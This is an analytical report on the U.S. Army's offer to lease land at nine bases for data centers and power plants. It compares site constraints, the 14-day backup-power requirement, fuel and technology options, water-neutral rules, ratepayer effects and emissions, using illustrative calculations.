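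The ban on wells may restrict a developer less than it seems to. The Army wants all bidders to avoid aquifers and look first to other sources, such as reused industrial water, according to Cook, so a plan that relied on wells would have been at a disadvantage anyway. TCE also evaporates easily, and the vapor can rise through soil into buildings, so a developer may have to seal the floors or ventilate the ground beneath them.

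If the Army again accepts bids for part of a base's land, a bidder could leave out the polluted parcel and use the other two. ServerNews mentions no pollution under those.

The Army conditionally selected CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, which is in the same county. CyrusOne is an experienced data center company and evidently thought it could build in this desert, which should reassure bidders at Tooele. But if CyrusOne builds, it will look for power equipment, construction crews and water in the same thinly populated area, with a head start of at least eight months.

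**Pine Bluff Arsenal** is beside the Arkansas River in southern Arkansas. It is largely a factory, where the Army makes smoke and white phosphorus munitions, as well as equipment that protects troops from chemical attack. Wilkins calls Pine Bluff and Tooele "logistics centers", a term that fits Tooele better.

In May the Army offered 50-year leases at Pine Bluff for mineral processing, along with land at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama and Fort Drum in New York. The documents attached to the Army's request include a summary of the Pine Bluff property, a "transformation strategy" for the arsenal and answers to questions from an industry day. A developer who reads them will know more about the base than is usual at the start of an eight-week competition. But they may describe different land from the November tract, and a minerals tenant may by now have a claim on some of it.

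A minerals plant could be useful to a nearby power plant because it would need electricity around the clock. The river is another advantage, since a developer could draw water from it instead of an aquifer if the state allows it. But the arsenal has a dirtier past than most bases. It made chemical weapons during the Second World War and biological weapons later, so a bank will want a thorough soil survey before it lends.

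**Sierra Army Depot** is in the high desert of Lassen County, California, north of Reno, Nevada. Dry air keeps metal from rusting, and the Army uses the depot mainly to store vehicles and other equipment long-term. Stored vehicles don't need the wide safety margins that explosives do, so the depot's work should limit a developer less than at the other three depots. In earlier decades the Army destroyed old munitions at Sierra by burning and detonating them in the open, which can leave metals and explosive residues in the ground.

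Sierra is remote, which reduces concerns about noise but makes almost everything else harder. A developer would have to bring in most of its workforce, and nearby towns have little water or housing to spare. A gas pipeline and a 345 kV power line cross the county on their way to Reno, and their distance from the offered land could decide whether anyone bids. A gas plant would also have to meet California's air quality rules, which are among the strictest in the country.

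### The training bases

The other five bases are mostly larger than the depots, but they use much of their land for people, vehicles and aircraft. A parcel that looks empty on a map may lie under a flight path or behind a firing range. Three of the five had other names between 2023 and 2025, so records from those years may list Fort Bragg as Fort Liberty, Fort Hood as Fort Cavazos and Fort Rucker as Fort Novosel.

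**Fort Bragg**, next to Fayetteville, North Carolina, is home to the 82nd Airborne Division and much of the Army's special operations command. The Army is offering three parcels totaling 385 acres, about a quarter of one percent of the base's roughly 160,000 acres. The parcels average 128 acres, slightly less than the smallest of the Air Force's sites at Edwards. Each could hold a medium-sized data center, but a developer who wanted a large campus would need all three, and would have to connect them if they don't touch.

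Mixed forest covers the 385 acres. Clearing it is simple construction work, but the region's pine forests are home to the red-cockaded woodpecker, which federal law protects. The Army manages large parts of Fort Bragg for the bird, and any nesting trees on the land could shrink the buildable area or delay the clearing. Tall exhaust stacks would also be a hazard to the paratroopers and aircraft that use the airspace over the base.

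The doubtful water supply is the hardest problem to judge from outside. The nearest main might be too small, which the developer could pay to fix. Or the area's utilities might have no water to sell, which would rule out evaporative cooling at any price.

**Fort Hood**, outside Killeen in central Texas, trains tank and other armored units. NewsNation, quoted by Political Wire, calls Fort Hood and Fort Bragg the Army's "two biggest installations", which is fair by number of soldiers but not by land. Fort Bliss covers more than a million acres, several times the area of either.

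The known concern at Fort Hood is water. Jason Walter, the Tulsa economist, told DefenseScoop that the Army's January answers to bidders' questions indicated likely effects on the neighboring city of Copperas Cove and some of its water resources. A developer may need an agreement with the city as well as the Army. Central Texas otherwise suits the project well. Texas produces more natural gas than any other state, and data center builders, suppliers and customers are already active there. Armored training is noisy and dusty, so a tenant would probably want a parcel well away from the ranges and would have to filter its air carefully.

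**Fort Rucker**, in southeastern Alabama, is where the Army trains its helicopter pilots. Students fly low and often at night, from a main airfield and many smaller landing fields nearby. A developer must notify the Federal Aviation Administration before building anything taller than 200 feet. Near a long runway, the threshold is lower and rises by one foot for every 100 feet of distance from the runway, so even a 60-foot stack a mile away would require notice. The agency may find no hazard, but its study takes time. Hot exhaust from turbines or cooling equipment can also shake a helicopter passing overhead. As the landlord, the Army will be cautious about this risk because it uses the base mainly to teach beginners to fly.

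**Joint Base Lewis-McChord**, south of Tacoma, Washington, combines an Army post with an airfield for large transport planes. It has the best location of the nine for a computing business, with the Seattle technology industry about an hour away and major power lines and a gas pipeline in the region. It is also the most hemmed in of the nine, with suburbs on several sides where residents would hear a power plant. The base has TCE in its groundwater too, and the Environmental Protection Agency put the old Fort Lewis Logistics Center on the Superfund list in 1989. If any of that pollution lies near the offered tract, it could matter more than the tract's size.

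**Fort McCoy**, in rural western Wisconsin, mostly trains reserve and National Guard units, which come for a few weeks at a time. The cool climate would help a data center, since outside air can do much of the cooling for a large part of the year. Smoke could be a nuisance, because the base sets controlled fires on its training land to clear dead, dry vegetation, according to a news brief in the Association of Defense Communities' *Air Force Leasing Land for Private Data Centers* (2025). A data center cooled by outside air would need enough other cooling to keep running with its vents closed when smoke drifted its way.

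### Why Fort Hood and Fort Bragg are on offer again

The Army has been trying to lease land at Fort Hood and Fort Bragg for almost a year. Its January request, reproduced by SAM Daily (2026), offered land for commercial data centers at "Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss, and/or Dugway Proving Ground". In March the Army announced developers only for Fort Bliss and Dugway, and in November it offered the land at Fort Hood and Fort Bragg again.

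The Army appears to have given no public reason for this. A water shortage alone seems unlikely to explain it, since Walter thought the January documents implied that Fort Bliss lacked water too, and Carlyle went ahead there anyway. Local opposition is another possible reason. Task & Purpose, a military news site, pointed out that in January the Army expected some opposition and asked bidders to assess "local sentiment and any risks or opposition" before they built.

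Size may better explain why Fort Bliss and Dugway won developers in March. Each tract has more than 1,200 acres, over three times as much as Fort Bragg has now, and a company planning a campus that it can keep enlarging would naturally look there first. But the acreage at Fort Hood is unknown, which weakens this guess. Defense One's list of viable data center proposals included both Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, so the Army may have had acceptable bids there but decided it wanted power plants that would keep the bases running in a blackout.

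The second offer is probably worse for a data center company than the first, because the lease is half as long and the project must now support the base for 14 days when the grid fails. The one clear improvement is for power companies, which can now bid without a data center.

### Which sites look easier

Tooele looks like the easiest to develop of the three bases whose land is known. It has the most acreage, its worst known problem affects only one of its three parcels, and a developer has already committed time to a similar site in the same county. Scarce water could still rule out some bidders, so companies that can cool their data centers with little water have an advantage.

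Fort Hood and Pine Bluff probably also belong near the top, though the evidence for them is thinner. Fort Hood has gas, customers and builders nearby. The main reason for doubt is that it failed to win a developer in March. Pine Bluff is already an industrial site, is beside a river and has been through one round of questions from prospective tenants. Either could drop down the list if its tract turns out to be small or badly placed.

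Blue Grass and Fort Bragg both look hard to develop. The Blue Grass site is a modest tract inside a munitions depot and lacks two utilities. It might suit a smaller data center for classified work, which could run on less power and cooling than a hyperscale one and which the Army would like even more. Fort Bragg's land has to be cleared before construction, its water supply is uncertain, and an earlier attempt to develop it ended without a selection.

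Fort Rucker and Joint Base Lewis-McChord look harder than average to build on because of Army flights and nearby suburbs. A developer can pay for a longer pipe, but it can't pay to remove these constraints. A well-placed parcel would avoid much of the problem, and the Army may have chosen one at each base.

Sierra and Fort McCoy are the hardest to rank. Both are rural, with no reported defects but no reported strengths in their utilities. At Sierra, the distance to the gas pipeline and the 345 kV line matters most. Sierra could be among the better sites if it is one mile from both, but at ten miles a bidder would have to cross a lot of desert, and perhaps other people's land, before it could sell any power.

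## How the projects must supply power

Every bidder has to offer a power plant that can run the host base without the public grid. When the grid fails, the plant must restore electricity to the base within one hour and keep it on for at least 14 days in a row, J News Network reports. Udinmwen also gives the 14-day figure. The rest of the time, the plant's owner makes money by running a data center or selling electricity.

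### Why the Army insists on a plant

Many developers would build a plant anyway, to avoid the long wait for a grid connection. The Army's own reason is to protect its bases from blackouts. According to the Atlantic Council (2025), a Washington think tank, bases in the continental United States get most of their electricity from the civilian grid. A local blackout therefore usually cuts power to the base too, and some sites have very little backup. The Pentagon's *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program*, a budget document, describes an Army Reserve center that has no generation and depends entirely on the local utility.

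Spare capacity on the grid is shrinking. In *The Hidden Security Challenge*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, Santos (2026) writes that demand is at a record high, the system has had too little investment, and state energy policies do not systematically account for what bases need. In a separate article, the Atlantic Council cites recent blackouts at bases and expects growing demand to force hard choices about whose power is restored first. A base that can supply its own power depends less on those choices.

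The Pentagon's leaders have the same goal, and on September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that every major base in the country would "generate its own power, independent of the civilian grid" (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon memo outlines plan to operationalize new ‘FORTRESS America’ program office*). The Army posted its request seven weeks later. Leasing land to power companies is one of the few ways to keep such a promise without asking Congress for the money.

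### An illustrative campus on an ordinary day

The rest of this section uses an invented example of a data center beside a base. The data center's computers draw 200 MW, and it just meets the Army's efficiency target, a PUE of 1.15. The base uses 40 MW in this example, but a big training base may use more, and a munitions depot probably uses much less.

data center = 200 MW × 1.15 = 230 MW

data center and base together = 230 MW + 40 MW = 270 MW

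On an ordinary day, the plant sends 230 MW to the data center over the developer's own wires, and the base probably keeps buying power from its usual supplier. A bidder proposing only a power plant would presumably have to sell all the plant's output to an outside buyer, as in the June round. The base would get power from the plant on ordinary days only if the Army took some of its rent as electricity or bought electricity under a separate contract.

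Most developers that build their own plants for data centers will still want a grid connection, because generators break down and need servicing. Suppose a developer buys 50 MW gas turbines, and five can power the data center. If each is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five will be working only 77 percent of the time. With a sixth turbine, at least five will be available 96.7 percent of the time. A seventh raises this to 99.6 percent and an eighth to 99.96 percent, which still leaves the data center short of power for about three hours a year. At an assumed $1,500 per kilowatt, the three spare turbines cost $225 million. A grid connection could replace some of them, so it is valuable even if the company rarely uses it.

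### What happens when the grid fails

First, the plant has to disconnect from the public grid, which engineers call islanding, so that it doesn't feed electricity into lines that repair crews think are dead. It must then match its output to the remaining demand almost immediately, or its protective equipment will shut it down. Finally, operators connect the base's circuits a few at a time, because switching on every motor and air conditioner together could overload the generators.

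A data center next door makes it easier to keep power on when the grid fails. The turbines that supply it are already running with a steady load on site, so losing the grid barely affects them. A plant that sells all its power to the grid loses its whole load at once and will often trip, or shut down automatically. It then needs a black start, which means starting up without outside electricity, usually with a battery or a small diesel generator. Engines and small turbines can do this well within an hour, but large plants that also make steam can take several hours from cold.

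The one-hour limit is much stricter than the June terms. In June the U.S. Army defined an outage as one lasting more than four hours, so the tenant had no duty in a shorter one. Most everyday outages, such as those from a fallen branch or a failed transformer, end sooner than that. The June terms might therefore have excused the tenant from nearly every outage at the base, whereas the November terms cover many of them. The change probably rules out any plant that needs a long warm-up, unless it is already running when the grid fails or is paired with equipment that starts faster.

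The Army has some evidence that an hour is realistic. Defense One (2025) quotes the Army's operations director for installations on how three bases recovered from Hurricane Helene in 2024. Two had already held successful black start exercises, in which a base cuts its power to test its backup, and they had electricity again within an hour. The third had not, and it took days. Three bases are a small sample, and the storm may have hit one harder than the others. Still, regular exercises cost little compared with a power plant, and the Army would be wise to require them in the leases.

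Congress separately requires that electricity for each base's critical missions be available at least 99.9 percent of the time by the end of fiscal year 2030, under the U.S. Code's *Energy resilience and energy security measures on military installations* section. That allows 8.8 hours without power a year. A base could have eight one-hour outages and stay within the limit, but a third four-hour outage, the length allowed under the June terms, would exceed it. For the most important missions, the Pentagon can require up to 99.9999 percent availability, which allows about 32 seconds without power a year. No plant that takes an hour to restore power can meet that standard, so command centers and similar buildings will still need their own batteries and generators.

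Whether backup power counts as rent is unsettled, but the U.S. Army said in its June announcement that backup power was a mandatory condition of the lease and "not considered the primary form of rent". If the same terms apply in November, the tenant will owe the Army something in addition to backup power. The word "primary" could still allow a partial credit, which a careful bidder will request.

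### The whole base or only its essential work

Published accounts of the November terms refer to electricity for "the host installation", which seems to mean the whole base. The June wording was less clear. In one passage the Army promised islanded power to the installation, and in another it promised "essential energy resilience capabilities" that would keep mission-critical operations going. The statute covers only the electricity that critical missions need.

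If 30 percent of the example base's 40 MW is essential, the plant has to supply only 12 MW in an outage. The other 28 MW would be demand from housing, shops, gyms and offices, which could manage with less.

In practice, the tenant may have to supply most of the base even if the lease requires less. Essential buildings are scattered around a base and often share circuits with ordinary ones. Powering the command post but not the bowling alley requires switches that can separate them, and on an old network these may cost more than a few extra megawatts of generation. A plant built for a 230 MW data center already has those megawatts. The Army will most likely treat the whole base as the load the tenant must supply, and cut off less important buildings only if fuel runs short. A bidder planning a small power plant with no data center has much more at stake, and should clarify the requirement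 before the January 6 deadline for questions.

Under either reading, buildings can still lose power if the fault is on the base. A working plant can't supply a hangar when a storm has brought down the wires between them, and the request makes the developer responsible only for its own project.

### Two weeks of fuel

Supplying the example base for 14 days takes

40 MW × 24 hours × 14 days = 13,440 megawatt-hours

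If the generators burn diesel, they will use about 780,000 gallons, assuming they need 8,000 British thermal units (Btu) of fuel per kilowatt-hour and a gallon of diesel contains about 137,400 Btu. Supplying the data center as well takes 90,720 megawatt-hours, which requires about 5.3 million gallons.

| Load in the outage | Power | Electricity over 14 days | Diesel | Natural gas instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
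| Essential loads only (30 percent of the base) | 12 MW | 4,032 MWh | 235,000 gallons | 2.2 million cubic feet a day |
| Whole base | 40 MW | 13,440 MWh | 780,000 gallons | 7.4 million cubic feet a day |
| Base and data center | 270 MW | 90,720 MWh | 5.3 million gallons | 50 million cubic feet a day |

The fuel for the base alone would fit in one steel tank about 60 feet across and 37 feet high. Filling it would cost about $3.1 million at an assumed $4 a gallon, a small part of the project's cost. Fuel for both the base and the data center would require seven such tanks and cost about $21 million. If the developer had this fuel delivered during the outage instead, about 42 tanker trucks would have to arrive every day for two weeks, while the region's fuel depots had no electricity.

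Hardly anyone will store that much diesel, so a campus will depend on its gas pipeline to keep computing through a long outage. Pipelines are buried and often keep working when power lines fall. But some of them use electric compressors, and gas wells and processing plants need electricity too. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas froze gas equipment, and power cuts then shut down more of it, leaving gas-fired plants short of fuel when the state most needed them. Fort Hood is in the middle of the affected area. A gas plant with no fuel stored on site could fail in the kind of emergency the Army is worried about.

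Shutting down the computers solves most of this problem. It cuts the campus's fuel use by 85 percent, so one tank is enough for the base. The developer can also build a 230 MW plant instead of a 270 MW one if the data center reduces its load by 40 MW, or about a sixth, to supply the base. At $1,500 per kilowatt, the smaller plant saves $60 million in equipment. If the data center shuts down entirely, the base can keep its power through several breakdowns, since any one of the 50 MW turbines can supply it.

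Some computing suits this arrangement. A company training an AI model saves its progress regularly and can resume later, and a large cloud company can send its users' requests to data centers elsewhere. But assuming each megawatt of computers earns $10 million a year, the data center would lose about $77 million in revenue during a two-week shutdown. Diesel to keep it running would cost about $18 million, so the owner would much rather burn fuel than switch off, as long as trucks or the pipeline could deliver it.

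The Army and its tenant could therefore disagree in a crisis about whether to keep the data center running. If the data center kept computing after the gas supply stopped and drew on the base's 780,000-gallon reserve, it would empty the tank in about two days. The lease needs to state which loads are shut off first and who decides. Giving the Army its own tank, with a valve the data center can't open, would be safer still.

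### Fourteen days or ninety

The 14-day figure is old. Microgrid Knowledge's *Navy Sets Two-Week Off-Grid Goals for Key Installations* describes a Navy plan, copied from an Army policy, for its most important facilities to be able to run off the grid for two weeks by September 2025. Pentagon officials are now working toward 90 days under FORTRESS, the program Hegseth announced with his promise of self-powered bases.

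Reports differ on how firm the 90-day figure is. *What is FORTRESS?* (Cook, 2026) attributes it to a memo by Hegseth that would require most bases to manage alone for at least three months. Despite its headline, *Pentagon orders bases to plan for 90 days without the grid* (Lin, 2026) describes a requirement still in development, known from internal planning documents that Fox News Digital obtained. Lin's version seems right, because Vincent's long quotations from Hegseth's speech and summary of the October 6 follow-up memo include no number of days. The 90-day figure covers water, fuel and communications as well as electricity.

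So the three-month rule does not yet bind anyone who bids in January, and it may not for a long time. Lin reports that a senior defense official said the Pentagon was still assessing about 500 bases and that fully meeting the goal could take decades. A trade magazine estimated the cost at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars.

The mismatch still matters because the leases are long. If the Army signs in 2027 or 2028, a tenant could be required to provide only two weeks of backup power until the early 2050s, while the rest of the Pentagon plans for three months. To cover the other 76 days, the Army would have to renegotiate with a tenant who has no obligation to agree, or pay for the backup some other way.

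How hard it is to provide those extra days of power depends on the fuel. A reactor that runs for years between refuelings can supply power for 90 days as easily as for 14. A gas plant can do so only if its pipeline keeps working. A diesel plant needs more than six times as much fuel storage for 90 days as for 14, which brings the total to about 5 million gallons for the example base.

That is slightly less than the 5.3 million gallons needed to run the base and the data center together for two weeks. If a campus had enough fuel to run both for 14 days but switched off the computers on the first day, it could run the base alone for 94 days. The Army could get most of the way to the new standard by reserving space for more tanks now and keeping the right to order a shutdown.

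Two of the nine bases are also due to get small nuclear reactors under a separate Army program called Janus. Skinner (2026), in *Map shows US military bases preparing for major power outages*, reports that the Army chose Antares Nuclear to build at Fort Bragg and a General Atomics company at Fort Hood, and wants the first Janus reactor working by September 2028. If the program roughly keeps to that schedule, a leased plant at either base would be a second backup in an outage, so the Army might accept a weaker backup offer there in return for more rent. At the other seven bases, the leased plant may be the only large source of power on base.

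### Which technologies fit

The Army will consider gas turbines, fuel cells, hydrogen systems, advanced nuclear reactors, batteries, and solar panels paired with generation that can run on demand. It has not published a preference. The table gives rough US costs and delivery times. Most of the figures date from 2025, and demand from data centers has probably raised some of them since.

| Technology | Approximate cost | Time from order to power | Use in a 14-day outage |
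|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | $1,200 to $1,800 per kW | 2 to 4 years | Good, if they can also burn stored diesel |
| Large gas turbines with a steam cycle | $2,000 to $2,500 per kW | 5 to 7 years | Slow to start, and poorly suited to a small load |
| Fuel cells running on natural gas | $3,000 to $4,000 per kW | Several months to 2 years | Good while the pipeline works |
| Hydrogen turbines or fuel cells | As above, plus fuel storage | 2 to 5 years | Possible, but the fuel is bulky and expensive |
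| Advanced reactors | $12,500 per kW or more | Mostly the 2030s | Excellent |
| Batteries | $200 to $300 per kWh stored | 1 to 2 years | Only the first minutes or hours |
| Solar panels | $1,100 to $1,500 per kW | 1 to 2 years | Saves fuel but can't carry the base |

**Gas turbines** are the obvious choice for most bidders, but they are hard to get. By late 2025 the main manufacturers of large turbines had sold most of what they could make before 2029 or 2030, so a company that orders one after signing a lease in 2027 could wait until the early 2030s. That wait would seriously reduce the time the company has to earn money under a 25-year lease.

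A single large turbine can also be too big to supply a base alone. A 270 MW turbine would have to run at 15 percent of capacity to supply a 40 MW base, but most large turbines exceed their pollution limits below about 40 percent. With several small turbines, operators can switch off the ones they don't need. Small turbines also arrive sooner and can usually burn diesel if the gas supply stops. They waste more fuel than a large plant with a steam cycle, which is a serious drawback if they run all year but hardly matters in a two-week emergency.

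**Fuel cells** make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They cost about twice as much per kilowatt as small turbines, but manufacturers can deliver them quickly, and a developer can add small units as the data center grows. Most can't switch to diesel, so to back up the example base for two weeks without a pipeline, the developer would have to store about 1.3 million gallons of liquefied natural gas in refrigerated tanks.

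**Hydrogen** is hard to recommend for this job. At 50 percent efficiency, the base would need about 800 metric tons for two weeks, more than twice the roughly 335 tons held by the liquid hydrogen tank that NASA built for its Moon rockets at Kennedy Space Center. At an assumed $6 a kilogram, hydrogen for ordinary operation would cost about $360 per megawatt-hour, compared with $32 for natural gas at $4 per million Btu. A bidder may offer turbines that could switch to hydrogen later, since this costs little and doesn't commit anyone to buying hydrogen.

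**Advanced reactors** suit the Army's purpose best because they need no fuel deliveries during an outage. But few exist, so they are the least likely option to be ready on the Army's timetable, and they are very expensive. In 2025 Ontario approved four 300 MW reactors at its Darlington site with a budget of C$20.9 billion, or about US$12,500 per kilowatt, and expects to finish the first around 2030. The Army's own small reactors will cost more per kilowatt. In August 2026 it announced awards of up to $2.2 billion for five bases, according to Lin, or up to $440 million a base on average. Even if each base got 20 MW, a high guess for reactors of this kind, that would be $22,000 per kilowatt.

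At $12,500 per kilowatt, 230 MW of reactors would cost about $2.9 billion, and the owner would have perhaps 15 to 18 years left on a 25-year lease to recover that cost. A reactor bid probably makes sense only if the Army grants an extension in advance or a large technology company is willing to pay well above the market price for the electricity. In June the Army capped reactors at 500 MW each, a limit most of the new designs would have met. The base would also need another power source, because a reactor sometimes has to shut down, and one that trips at the start of an outage may take more than an hour to restart.

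A **battery** that could supply the example base for the first hour would hold 40 megawatt-hours and cost about $8 million at $200 per kilowatt-hour. It could also start the turbines and smooth out the sudden swings in demand that AI training causes. A battery that could supply the base for the full two weeks would cost about $2.7 billion and would almost never discharge completely.

**Solar panels** need too much land to supply a base on their own. In a sunny place, they average about a quarter of their full output over a year, so supplying the 40 MW base would take about 160 MW of panels on 1,120 acres, not counting the batteries needed at night. About 43 MW of panels would fit on 300 acres. Over two weeks, they would produce about a quarter of the base's electricity and save about 210,000 gallons of diesel. That would help in a long July outage, but panels in Wisconsin would produce much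 less in January.

Most bids will probably combine small gas turbines or fuel cells with a battery and some diesel. This is the cheapest way to meet both the one-hour and the 14-day requirements with available equipment. Such a campus would keep the base running through most emergencies, but the data center would depend on natural gas for its daily operation throughout the lease.

### Whether neighbors would pay less

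Supporters of on-site power argue that it protects ordinary customers, because the utility doesn't have to build power plants for the data center and spread the cost over everyone's bills. This is broadly right. A campus that generates its own 230 MW adds far less to local costs than one that draws 230 MW from the grid around the clock, though it can still add some.

If the data center relies on the grid when its turbines fail, the utility has to keep 230 MW of lines, transformers and generation ready for a customer that may use them for only a few days a year. Utilities recover much of their fixed cost through charges on each kilowatt-hour sold, so the data center would pay very little. Other customers would make up the difference unless regulators set a standby charge high enough to cover the reserved capacity. A cold spell could also interrupt the gas supply and send the data center to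 the grid just when households are using the most electricity. A utility could avoid this by offering a connection that it may cut off in an emergency, which would be cheaper for everyone but worth less to the data center.

The House almost unanimously passed a Ratepayer Protection Act aimed at the energy costs of data centers, according to a headline in ExecutiveGov. The Air Force asks its own bidders for a "mitigation and contingency plan" on energy and water, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, but it doesn't require data centers to supply the base with backup power.

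The projects could raise energy costs even for people who live far from a base. The example data center would burn about 43 million cubic feet of gas a day. Nine like it would burn about 380 million, roughly a third of one percent of US production, which is too little to move the national price much. Prices could rise more where pipelines are already full in winter, and the Army's campuses would be only a small part of a much larger group of data centers turning to gas at the same time. The campuses also compete with utilities for turbines. If a developer outbids a utility for a place in the queue, the utility's customers may pay more for a plant that is built later, even though the data center uses none of the utility's power.

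Some projects would help local electricity customers. Projects with spare turbines could sell power to the grid on the hottest afternoons, when it is most valuable. A plant built without a data center would probably help customers most, since all of its output would add to the local supply, but the Army prefers bids that include a data center.

In a regional blackout, nearby communities would get little power from either type. With the data center shut down, a 230 MW plant serving a 40 MW base would have 190 MW of unused capacity. The utility could use some of it to restart its own network if the lease allowed it and the fuel lasted. An agreement to do this would cost the Army very little and might improve its relations with those communities.

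State utility law could prevent some of these campuses from operating as planned. In most of the nine states, one utility has the exclusive right to sell electricity to final customers in its territory. If one company owns the power plant and another owns the data center beside it, selling power between them may be illegal, even over a private wire. This could be a problem at Fort Bragg, because North Carolina applies the rule strictly. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that a nonprofit had acted as a public utility by selling solar power to a single church in Greensboro.

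One way around the problem is for a single company to own both the plant and the data center and supply itself. The plant can also sell its output to the local utility, which resells it to the data center at a markup that takes away part of the saving from on-site power. Fort Hood in Texas and Tooele in Utah are likely to be easier, because Texas has a competitive retail market and a 2025 Utah law lets new customers of 100 MW or more buy from suppliers other than the usual utility. A developer could also argue that state utility law doesn't apply on a federal base, but the June terms required tenants to obey all applicable state laws, and a long dispute with a state commission would use up years of the lease.

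## Water, pollution and environmental review

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The example campus's 200 MW of computers therefore produce about 200 MW of heat day and night, and evaporating water is often the cheapest way to remove it. By July 2026, members of Congress had already raised alarms about the water and energy needs of data centers on bases, according to *Pentagon's Military Base Data Center Plans Draw Congressional Scrutiny* (Prior, 2026).

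### How much water a campus could use

In an evaporative system, pipes carry heat from the computers to a cooling tower, where fans blow air past falling water. Some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. Evaporating a liter removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so cooling the computers evaporates about 1.5 liters for each kilowatt-hour they use. Minerals stay behind in the remaining water, and operators have to drain the tower regularly to keep the minerals from building up. Draining raises total water use to about 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour.

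For an illustrative campus with 200 MW of computers running all year:

200,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 1.8 liters = 3.15 billion liters, or about 830 million gallons a year

That is 2.3 million gallons a day, roughly what a town of 25,000 people sends to its sewage plant. About four-fifths of it evaporates, and the rest becomes salty wastewater. Cook reports that many existing data centers send this wastewater to public treatment plants, but a small plant near a rural depot might struggle with so much salt.

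At least one operating site uses this much water. Google reported that its data centers in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used close to a billion gallons in 2023. But most data centers use far less water per unit of computing. Cook estimates that all US data centers use 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, which works out to around 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour if they use about 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Nine evaporative campuses like the example would use 7.5 billion gallons a year, or about 40 percent of that national total.

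The power plant may add to the data center's water use. Simple gas turbines, which most bidders will probably offer, need little water. A gas plant with a steam cycle and a cooling tower evaporates about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, or 400 million gallons a year at 230 MW. A conventional reactor with the same output would evaporate about 1.35 billion gallons a year, more than cooling the computers would.

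### Cooling with almost no water

A company can avoid most of this by circulating coolant through sealed pipes and releasing the heat through large radiators with fans, known as dry coolers. The term "closed loop" can mislead because it means only that the coolant near the computers circulates in sealed pipes. Some closed loops still pass their heat to an outdoor cooling tower that evaporates water, so the Army will need to know how a system releases its heat outdoors.

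Dry coolers work only while the outside air is cooler than the coolant. On hot days, older equipment also needs chillers, which are large refrigeration machines that use a lot of electricity. The table shows how this could affect the example campus. The PUE values are assumptions, and a real design could do better or worse.

| Cooling method | PUE | Water a year | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
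| Evaporative towers | 1.15 | 830 million gallons | 230 MW |
| Dry for three-quarters of the heat, evaporative for the rest | 1.20 | 210 million gallons | 240 MW |
| Dry coolers with chillers | 1.25 | Very little | 250 MW |
| Dry coolers with chips that accept warm coolant | 1.15 | Very little | 230 MW |

Dry coolers with chillers would need 20 MW more power than evaporative towers. At $1,500 per kilowatt, the extra generators would cost $30 million, or $2.8 million a year at a 7 percent return over 20 years. The gas to run them would cost another $5.6 million a year. Together, these costs come to about $10 per thousand gallons of water saved, more than many towns charge for water. But the yearly total of $8.4 million is 0.4 percent of the $2 billion the computers could earn, at the $10 million per megawatt assumed earlier.

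The option in the table's last row may let bidders save both water and power. Some of the newest AI servers accept coolant at 45°C (113°F), so dry coolers can work without chillers on all but the most extreme days, even in Texas. A bidder with older or air-cooled computers would find it harder to save water and still reach the Army's PUE of 1.15. The Army describes that figure as a target and the water rule as a requirement, so a bidder that can't meet both should give up some efficiency.

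### What "net-neutral" could mean

The Army's November request requires water use that is net-neutral or better, according to J News Network. Avoiding aquifers and looking first to sources such as reused industrial water appear to be only preferences. The Army has become stricter about water over the year. In January it asked for plans to use water efficiently in cooling, computing and energy equipment, as Strategic Partnerships reported. In June, Col. Oliver told Defense One that data center proposals must include net-zero water use.

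News coverage of the November request gives no definition of "net-neutral" or method of measuring it. The most natural definition comes from the Army's Net Zero program, which began in 2011 and included Joint Base Lewis-McChord as a pilot site for water. Under that program, a base had to limit its use of fresh water and, over a year, return enough water to the same watershed to avoid depleting it. But nobody has said that this definition applies to the new leases.

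The definition could greatly change a bidder's costs. Suppose the example campus buys all 830 million gallons from a city's wastewater plant. If the Army counts only fresh water, the campus uses none and complies from its first day. If the Army counts all the water that leaves the watershed, the campus has to replace the roughly 680 million gallons that evaporate, because a river or farms downstream may have relied on that wastewater.

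Oliver told Defense One that the Army was encouraging Carlyle to build a new well at Fort Bliss to feed the desalination plant that supplies the base. This would offset the water used to cool the data center and might make the project "net-positive", though he said the Army didn't yet know whether the engineering would work. The plant treats salty groundwater, so the well would add to the drinking water supply by taking more water out of the ground. That could count as an offset if the rule covers only the public water supply, and not the aquifer.

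The timing of water use also matters because evaporative cooling uses the most water in summer, when rivers are low and people water their lawns. Under a yearly average, a company could take water in August and return it in January.

A campus with dry cooling uses so little water that it could meet almost any definition of the term. If the Army leaves the term vague, careful bidders have another reason to choose dry cooling, but less careful bidders could argue later about what it requires.

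### Exhaust, carbon and noise

Burning gas produces fine particles, some formaldehyde, and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The amount of nitrogen oxides depends mainly on the equipment that cleans the exhaust. Turbines running at 230 MW all year would release about 740 tons of nitrogen oxides if they emitted 25 parts per million, or about 74 tons if catalysts cut that to 2.5 parts per million.

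The best-known example in operation is xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company brought in turbines to avoid waiting for the grid. In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 turbines totaling 247 MW, close to the size of the example plant. The permit limits nitrogen oxides to 87 tons a year. Before that, the site had as many as 35 turbines, which lawyers opposing the project estimated could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year if they ran constantly without the extra controls.

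Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, found from satellite data that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide near the Memphis data center had risen 79 percent since it opened. The area also has other industry, so the turbines may not account for the whole increase. Tests commissioned by the city found no pollutant at a dangerous level, but they did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. At a remote base, fewer people would breathe the exhaust, but soldiers and their families would be among the closest.

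Catalysts do not remove carbon dioxide, and the example plant would emit about 850,000 metric tons of it a year, as much as roughly 185,000 cars. That is about 940 pounds per megawatt-hour, somewhat above the average for US grid power. Each 1 percent of the natural gas that leaks between the well and the turbine adds about 10 percent to the climate effect over a century, because methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide. Using chillers to save water would raise the plant's carbon emissions by almost 9 percent.

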